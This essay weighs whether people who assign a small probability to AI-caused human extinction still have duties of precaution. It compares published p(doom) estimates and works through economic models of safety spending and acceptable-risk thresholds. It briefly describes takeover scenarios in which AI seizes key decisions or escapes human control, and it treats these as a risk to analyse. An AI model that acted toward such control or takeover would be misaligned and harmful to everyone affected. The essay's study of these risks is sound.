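# Whether a Small Credence in AI Catastrophe Still Obliges Precaution

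## Disbelief as a small probability: terms and estimates

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction. Many others in the field do not believe this, which can mean either that they expect AI not to kill us or that they are certain it will not. Many sceptics are not certain, and when pressed for a figure they give a small probability, perhaps 1 percent or 1 in 10,000. The ethical question is what such a person must still do, particularly if she is building the technology herself.

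An everyday case illustrates most of the terms. A driver is about to reverse out of her driveway. She doubts that a child is behind her, because few children live on her street and she has never found one behind the car before. Nearly everyone thinks she should look anyway.

A driver's *credence* that a child is behind her car is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose it is 1 in 10,000. She may also have an *outright belief* that nobody is there, meaning she takes this to be true and reasons from it as settled. It is disputed whether that belief entitles her to act on it. *Expected harm* is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. If reversing onto a child would kill the child, the expected harm of reversing without looking is one ten-thousandth of a death. That is small, but looking over her shoulder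 takes two seconds. Looking is a *precaution*, a step someone takes to reduce a possible harm before knowing whether it would occur. For an AI developer, precautions range from extra testing to not building the system at all. The driver also has a *duty of care* to take reasonable steps to avoid harming anyone her driving may harm. This duty applies before she knows whether a child is there, because it would otherwise do little to prevent harm.

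The developer's situation is more complicated than the driver's, partly because people have different events in mind. In AI circles, a person's credence in disaster is informally called *p(doom)*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction by "doom," while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), follows a common usage in which "existential" risk includes both extinction and futures where humans survive in a drastically worse condition from which they can never recover. Forecasters often ask about a lesser event, the death of more than a tenth of all people within five years. At that threshold, about 800 million people would die and more than seven billion would survive.

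The driver can also prevent any injury by keeping her foot on the brake, whereas an AI developer cannot remove the danger by stopping work, because other developers carry on. So we have to distinguish *total risk*, the probability that catastrophe happens at all, from *marginal risk*, the amount by which one agent's act changes that probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses marginal reasoning to explain why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he did not know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. If the cut is read as a tenth of a percentage point, this figure is the same whether the total risk is 1 percent or 30 percent. But a person whose credence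 is 0.01 percent could not accept the figure as it stands, because she thinks the total risk is smaller than the proposed cut.

What a person ought to do is separate from whether she is to blame. A driver who reverses without looking and hits nothing has still done something she ought not to have done. A driver may kill a child and deserve no blame if her rear camera showed an empty driveway because of a fault nobody could have known about. Blame depends partly on how someone came to be ignorant. Gowers admits that part of him had resisted thinking about AI risk because he feared it would force moral responsibilities on him that he would rather avoid. That reaction is understandable, but a person who keeps her credence low by not reading about the subject has a weaker excuse than one who has studied the arguments and remains unpersuaded.

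### The published estimates

Growiec and Prettner match nine scenarios to the p(doom) of well-known people and groups in a table. The two lowest figures are 0.38 percent, for "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions), and below 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and former chief AI scientist at Meta. The figures come from the *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI warns that the people on its list do not share a definition of doom and often give no time horizon.

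The 0.38 percent figure comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022 and described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The figure is the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. The experts' figure was 3 percent. For the lesser event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters gave 2.13 percent and the experts 12 percent, about four to six times their estimates for extinction. Individual answers on extinction ranged from below one in a million to more than a third, and seven participants answered exactly zero. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so the same people might answer differently now.

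LeCun's figure is harder to pin down. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, a news story from April 2024, put his estimate below 0.01 percent, "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", but gave no quotation from him and no time horizon. PauseAI's entry for LeCun carries the same remark about an asteroid, and the TechRadar story ends by sending readers to an online list of such figures, so TechRadar may have taken the number from a list. Growiec and Prettner give his estimate as below 0.01 percent in their table but as "a confident 0%" in their text. The difference matters because there is some expected harm to weigh at 0.01 percent and none at 0.

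LeCun's recent remarks contain no number. In September 2026, Axios reported that he considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) followed a few weeks later. A person can have no concerns about an event without giving it a probability of zero. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 percent, and something a lot less likely than that could still be far likelier than 0.01 percent. It seems best to treat 0.01 percent as a marker for very strong scepticism, whether or not LeCun would accept the figure.

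A low total can also hide quite different reasons for doubt. Growiec and Prettner divide p(doom) into four parts: the probability *p*₁ that "transformative" AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans; the probability *p*₂ that it then takes over the key decisions; the probability *p*₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start; and the probability *p*₄ that goals which began well go wrong later and the system cannot correct them. Then

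p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

For the superforecasters, Growiec and Prettner use 0.2 for *p*₁ and 0.1 for each of the other three probabilities, which gives 0.002 + 0.0018, or 0.38 percent. These inputs are their own illustrations, not anyone's stated opinion. Part of the low total comes from an 80 percent chance that transformative AI never arrives in the period, and a company trying to build it can hardly rely on its own failure for safety. If the technology does arrive, the same inputs give 0.38 ÷ 0.2, or 1.9 percent. The result for LeCun (0.5, then 0.01 three times) rises only from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, because his inputs place the doubt almost entirely in what happens after arrival.

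Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, are somewhat higher. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the mean forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. They also repeat the caveat that forecasters on the site can safely predict survival, since nobody will be around to lose points if they are wrong.

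Surveys of AI researchers go higher again, but the main one is getting old. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. One version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without a time horizon. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records 1,321 answers to it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, a gap that points to a minority with very high estimates. In July 2025 Katja Grace, answering a query from AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, said that results from a 2024 survey should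 be out soon. Yet *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November 2026, still takes the 2023 answers as its human baseline. (The 10 percent in its title comes from putting the same question to 241 language models. Since such models learn from human writing, this is hardly independent evidence.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest expert estimates, collected between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5 and 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical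 tasks. The probability of extinction must be lower, but the panel's estimates don't show how much lower.

The subject reached the general news in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model. Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human goals), replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of the probability that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger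 rates the risk from existing models as low and worries about later systems that improve themselves. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His figure is at least 26 times the superforecasters' and covers a much shorter period.

Other researchers backed the warning without endorsing the number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which is different from extinction. Critics such as Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, object to putting any figure on the danger because no one has a record of predicting such things.

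| Whose estimate | Date | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, according to TechRadar | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | none given | below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Metaculus users, according to Growiec and Prettner | March 2026 | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | about 3% |
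| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none given | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Hubinger, according to Maxwell | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | above 10% |

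If Hubinger is right about the odds, hardly anyone would deny that the people building these systems must take great care. It is harder to say what a sceptic is obliged to do, and sceptics usually do not dispute how bad extinction would be. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the long-run control of superintelligence practically impossible. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects gradual development in which countermeasures keep pace.

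Credences of 1 percent, 0.38 percent and 0.01 percent can stand for the sceptic's position. The first is a round number for someone who thinks the danger remote but real, the second is the superforecasters' median, and the third is the ceiling that news reports attribute to LeCun. To make them comparable, this section treats each as a credence that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The highest is a hundred times the lowest, and it would be surprising if the same obligations held at both. The question is whether a person with each credence has duties of precaution, and how strong those duties are.

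## The expected-harm argument, premise by premise

People who think a sceptic still has duties of precaution usually reason from the number of people who would die. Even a small chance of killing everyone is a large expected harm, and someone who can reduce a large harm at a modest cost ought to do it. Applied to a developer of advanced AI, the argument runs:

1. The probability that AI will cause human extinction is above zero.
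2. Extinction would kill everyone alive, which at present means about 8.2 billion people.
3. A person ought to take a precaution if it prevents more expected harm than it costs.
4. Some precaution open to the developer would lower the probability of extinction, and would prevent more expected harm than it costs.
5. So the developer ought to take that precaution.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. The probability and the death toll determine how expensive a precaution can be before premise 4 becomes false. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk prevents 8.2 million expected deaths if the risk is 1 percent, and 820 if it is one in a million.

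| Credence | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented by removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 8.2 million |
| 0.38% | about 31 million | about 3.1 million |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | 820 |

Hardly any sceptics can reject the premise that the probability is above zero, though seven tournament participants did so by answering exactly zero. The death toll looks equally safe, although if extinction came in 2095, most of the dead would be people who are not yet born today. They would still be victims whose lives ended early, so counting them doesn't commit anyone to the more contested view that it is bad when people never come to exist.

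Premise 3 is the argument's main moral premise. It is hard to deny in ordinary cases, such as the driver who looks before reversing. Some philosophers refuse to extend this reasoning to tiny chances of enormous harms, which is the objection from fanaticism. "Cost" also has to include any benefits lost by taking the precaution, such as those of a useful technology it delays, as well as the salaries of the people who carry it out.

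### The premise that often goes missing

Many public versions of the argument leave out the claim that a precaution would work and wouldn't be too burdensome. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who considers even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe like extinction "not acceptable". That may be true, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to act. If physicists found a 1 percent chance that a nearby star would sterilise the Earth, and nobody could do anything about it, nobody would have an obligation to reduce the risk, however appalling it was.

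The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence signed by many AI researchers, has the same gap. It calls for mitigating the risk to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without specifying what mitigation would cost or achieve. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the public's alarm at a 10 percent p(doom) to the reaction of an airline passenger who learns that Boeing's next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison is persuasive partly because premise 4 obviously holds for the passenger, who can refuse to fly. The public has no similar way to avoid an AI catastrophe, and a developer that stops work does not stop its competitors.

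Gowers is more careful, giving his figure of eight million expected lives only on the explicit condition that mathematicians can reduce the risk by 0.1 percent. He also reports that Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who founded the institute Gowers advises, readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematical research.

Premise 4 can fail because the precaution costs too much or because it doesn't lower the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), an online discussion of AI safety spending, says that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse one another of having increased it. If even some of those accusations are right, we cannot assume that money labeled "safety" reduces expected deaths.

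### Counting only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for precaution works even for people who don't care about trillions of possible descendants. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that the United States government already uses for road safety and pollution.

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. On that definition, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one over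 the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The next step is to put a price on reducing such a risk. American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, derived from what people pay for small improvements in safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

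Shulman and Thornley estimate that a set of measures against all three dangers would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would cut the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that sum at 7 percent a year for a decade leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if people born later are excluded. The calculation also leaves out lives saved in other countries. These inputs are deliberately cautious, and with those Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

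The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand worlds that fit our evidence. That is a judgment, and a sceptic about AI will not fully share it, because she rejects Ord's 10 percent estimate. But AI accounts for little of the cost, since Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The next table shows how much of the AI risk that $10 billion would have to remove to pay for itself at each credence, using their cautious inputs and again counting only American lives. The calculation is not theirs, and it treats the whole credence as a risk of extinction at the end of one decade. If most of the danger came later, discounting would shrink the sums.

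| Credence | Value of removing the whole risk | Share of the risk a $10 billion programme must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11.7 trillion | 0.09% |
| 0.38% | $4.5 trillion | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | $117 billion | 8.5% |
| 1 in a million | $1.2 billion | cannot break even |

At a credence of 1 percent or 0.38 percent, the programme has to reduce the risk very little to break even. At 0.01 percent, it must remove about a twelfth of the risk, and a reasonable person could doubt that it would. A cheaper measure, such as a test that costs $1 million, would break even at the same credence if it removed about a thousandth of 1 percent of the risk.

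These sums all treat extinction as a very large number of separate deaths, but governments may not value it that way. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, roughly estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid deflection lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of only about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of standard figures. Perhaps people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do this work, which makes the second explanation seem more likely to me than it would if voters disliked the programme.

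Low spending on asteroids shows how governments behave, but it is weak evidence about how they should behave. The asteroid case also bears on how small a risk can justify action. Chevalier cites an annual probability of about 1 in 700,000 for an asteroid that might bring down civilization. Over the years to 2100, that adds up to roughly 0.01 percent, which is also the ceiling on LeCun's credence in AI doom. The United States still pays for a defence against asteroids, and in 2022 NASA showed that such a defence can work when it changed the path of a harmless one. Nobody has comparably demonstrated a defence against an AI that escapes human control, so premise 4 is better supported for asteroids.

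### What future generations add

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the lesser war could rebuild and civilization might last for a very long time.

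Prompting can move many people towards his view. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

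Nick Bostrom estimated the loss in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth can support a billion people at a time and stays habitable for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the present population. By this estimate, it hardly matters whether a sceptic's credence is 1 percent or one in a million, since either would justify enormous sacrifices.

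Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much. A government that acted on it would have reason to pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and to build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. It would have to fund these programs by raising taxes and cutting spending on pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the argument, because voters would not accept this. They add that governments would lose little safety by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures already pass it and later ones achieve less. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1 percent chance of ending civilization, and either of two measures would halve that chance. The first measure adopted would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the second would remove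 only a quarter of a point.

Their objection is about what governments can do, and Bostrom could still be right about what is at stake. Someone who gives future people equal weight can also think there is a limit to what anyone may demand of the living. But that limit has to come from some other part of morality, and the number of future people doesn't help determine it. The version of the argument that counts only present people has a practical advantage for a sceptical developer, because her obligations vary with her credence, as one would expect.

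### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones (2025) also leaves future generations out of his main calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He then values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

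This gives the value of removing the whole risk. To work out how much to spend when money removes only part of it, Jones imagines a representative person who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. Extinction may strike once, at the end of the period, with a probability δ(*x*) that falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

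Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of consumption now, *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending,

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one unit less. The right side is the reduction in the probability of extinction from spending that unit, multiplied by the discounted value of the life it protects. If the left side is already larger when spending is zero, the person should spend nothing.

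Jones then has to say how well spending works. He supposes that some share φ of the initial risk δ₀ is removable, and that each further unit of spending removes less than the one before:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−*kx*).

The coefficient *k* measures effectiveness (Jones writes it as α*N*). He sets it by asking what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety. His baseline values are:

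| Quantity | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Initial extinction risk, δ₀ | 1% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes, ξ | 0.5 |
| Length of the period, *T* | 10 years |
| Value of remaining life | 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million) |
| Discount factor | 0.99 a year |
| Curvature of utility, θ | 2 |
| Weight on future generations | 0 |

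With these values *k* is −*T* ln(1 − ξ), or 6.93. The value of life needs an adjustment, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. That lowers 180 to 135, and discounting lowers it to about 122. Putting the risk function into the condition for the best level of spending gives Jones's equation 6:

exp(*kx*) = *k*φδ₀ · β*V*/*u*′(*c*).

When θ is 2, marginal utility *u*′(*c*) is 1/*c*². If income is 1, the equation becomes

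exp(6.93*x*) = 423δ₀(1 − *x*)².

If the risk is 1 percent, Jones's optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the optimum is 8.3 percent of GDP. If the risk is 1 percent but only a fifth of it can be removed, the optimum is 5.9 percent.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied them, with the initial risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those with a low risk, ineffective spending, or both. Jones notes that optimal spending is also zero when the risk is 0.1 percent and everything else is at its baseline.

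### The equation at a sceptic's credence

Jones did not solve his equation for the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or for 0.01 percent, but the formula above can be applied to both. Spending is worthwhile only if 423δ₀ is greater than 1, which requires a credence above 1/423, or about 0.24 percent. A credence of 0.38 percent therefore supports spending 5.3 percent of GDP, while 0.01 percent and one in a million are far too low to support any spending.

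These percentages, however, conflict with Jones's own valuation of the risk. In Jones's set-up, *x* is a share of income over the whole ten years, so 15.8 percent of GDP means 15.8 percent every year for a decade. For a person with an average income, that comes to about $134,000 to remove only a third of a 1 percent risk, yet Jones values removing *all* of that risk at $100,000. The equation seems to mix units, because it measures spending against ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's consumption. Using the same unit for both divides the value of life by ten and makes every cut-off ten times higher.

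| Change from Jones's baseline | Cut-off from his equation | Cut-off with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| One future generation counts | 0.064% | 0.64% |
| All the risk is removable, and a year's GDP removes 99% of it | 0.018% | 0.18% |
| About 8.5 future generations count | 0.01% | 0.1% |

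The rows for future generations use Jones's assumptions that each generation is as large as the present population and that each of its members has twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. With one such generation, his equation gives optimal spending of 29.5 percent of GDP at a 1 percent risk.

With matching units, Jones's baseline supports no spending even at 1 percent, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. That undercuts his headline figures, but his general conclusion could still hold. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify large sums. Over a decade, spending at that rate costs a tenth of a year's GDP. It would pay for itself if it removed about 8 percent of a 1 percent risk. In Jones's baseline it removes a little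 over 3 percent, so it would need to be about two and a half times as effective as he supposes, and nobody knows the effectiveness of safety spending to within that factor.

Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about what spending can achieve. They expect $400 billion to reduce the risk they count for the decade by about 5 percent, or 0.1 of 1.85 percentage points. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, the same money would reduce it by less than half of 1 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of about twelve, and neither rests on measurement. This difference explains why a credence of 0.01 percent can support a $10 billion programme under one set of assumptions and no spending under the other.

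It is unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (the date on the slides must be a slip, since they discuss the 2025 model), points out that the costs of fighting Covid were better defined than the nature of an investment in AI safety. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to budget for safety separately. A developer's decision to test a system for another month, for example, is hard to express as a share of GDP, and its effect per dollar could be much greater or smaller than the average Jones has in mind.

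Growiec and Prettner reach a more demanding result. They find that even with LeCun's low estimates, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, whereas actual spending on AI safety is close to zero. But their comparison assumes that this spending guarantees safety, so it doesn't address how effective real spending would be. The inputs they use for LeCun here also apply only after AI has taken over, and imply a risk of about 2 percent in that case, so the result seems to have little bearing on someone whose overall credence is 0.01 percent.

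Even when a calculation of this kind favours precaution, it does not by itself establish that the developer has a duty to act. Chevalier finds it hard to dispute that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but she notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending. She suggests national governments as the natural candidates. If a precaution is worth $100 billion to Americans as a whole and costs $10 billion, someone should make sure it is taken. A company that would bear the entire cost and receive only a small part of the benefit may reply that the public should pay. That reply is weaker when the company's own product creates the danger, just as the driver cannot ask her neighbours to compensate her for the two seconds she spends looking behind her car.

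## How much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify

If advanced AI would cure cancer, a company that spends another year testing its system delays the cure by a year, and that delay could matter far more than the money spent on testing. A person who thinks AI is 1 percent likely to kill everyone may therefore accept that the expected harm is enormous and still think the risk is worth taking. This view implies an *acceptable-risk threshold*, the highest probability of extinction that the benefits of building AI would justify.

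The case for a high threshold begins with the dangers of not building superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that everyone now alive is on course to die too. He argues that building superintelligence is more like a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, since people who refuse to play roulette are safe. Superintelligence might cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help to prevent wars and counter engineered pandemics. It could also make people much richer. At the 2 percent growth the United States has averaged for 150 years, incomes double every 35 years, but at 10 percent they would double every seven.

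### What extra wealth is worth

Before he turned to safety spending, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed faster growth against extinction. (A journal published the paper the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).) In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. An imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare must decide when to stop. Another year is worthwhile as long as

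δ*v*(*c*) ≤ *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones puts *v* at about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The first year of AI therefore costs 6 percent of a year's consumption in expected loss of life and brings a gain of 10 percent. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and the planner stops when *v* reaches 10.

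How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so *v* rises slowly. The planner therefore uses AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 percent risk of extinction over that period. If people survive, they end up consuming 55 times as much as today.

This figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the first year's loss is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain to 10 percent, so even a planner with log utility stops immediately.

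Economists describe how fast extra consumption loses its value with a *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, γ, which is 1 for log utility. A person with log utility would just accept an even chance of doubling or halving her income for life. If γ is 2, she would accept the gamble only if the possible loss were no more than a third, and if γ is 3, no more than about a quarter. Jones uses the function

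*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

and chooses the constant *ū* so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. Death counts as zero. The next table applies his function to some larger incomes.

| Consumption as a multiple of today's | Wellbeing per year, log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 | 10 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
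| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, unlimited wealth can raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, while extinction reduces it from 6 to 0. A planner would therefore accept an extinction risk of at most one in seven. The real threshold is lower, because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without that risk.

In Jones's second model, consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI. Adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, but if humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year. He also considers AI that cuts the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption.

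| γ | Threshold with 10% growth | With 10% growth and half the mortality | With infinite consumption, mortality unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarised these results as a 33 percent risk for log utility, "2% or less" for greater risk aversion, and 25 percent if AI halves mortality. The second figure is slightly too low for a γ of 2, but the pattern is clear. Jones explains it by saying that people who already live well don't need a fourth flat-screen television but would like more years to enjoy their lives.

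Medical progress raises the threshold so much because longer life does not lose its value the way extra consumption does. For an individual, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI, so a planner who considers only individuals' chances of death will accept some risk of death from AI to reduce the risk from cancer. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this trade because they think a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Accounting for this view would lower all his thresholds.

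Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the threshold. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does nothing for health, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91 percent figure depends on AI being available now or never. If people could build it safely fifty years later, nearly all those later generations would live longer anyway. Jones notes that he has left out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

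### A much lower threshold

Growiec and Prettner also compare building AI with never building it, but some of their thresholds are thousands of times lower. They suppose that AI takes over the key decisions and then either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With future welfare discounted at 3 percent a year, they find that the highest acceptable risk is about 45 percent if the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, 0.28 percent if it is 1.5, and 0.001 percent if it is 2. (One sentence in their paper misprints the middle figure as 0.0028 percent.) They consider 1.5 realistic, and at that level even the superforecasters' credence of 0.38 percent would rule out building AI.

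The difference comes mostly from how they value life. Their utility function measures consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and gives a life at that minimum a value of zero. Their thresholds imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, which suggests that they measured consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. On that scale, people today already have nearly all the wellbeing that money can provide, so growth would add almost nothing.

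It also makes life extremely valuable relative to money. The last two columns below, which are not from Growiec and Prettner, show what a year of life is worth in their model and what the thresholds would be if that year were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Published threshold | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Threshold if that value is 6 |
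|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 7.8% |

If a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption, people would pay almost anything to reduce a small risk of death, but they don't. A more ordinary value of life doesn't produce such low thresholds for acceptable extinction risk. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent can therefore reject these thresholds without being unusually fond of risk.

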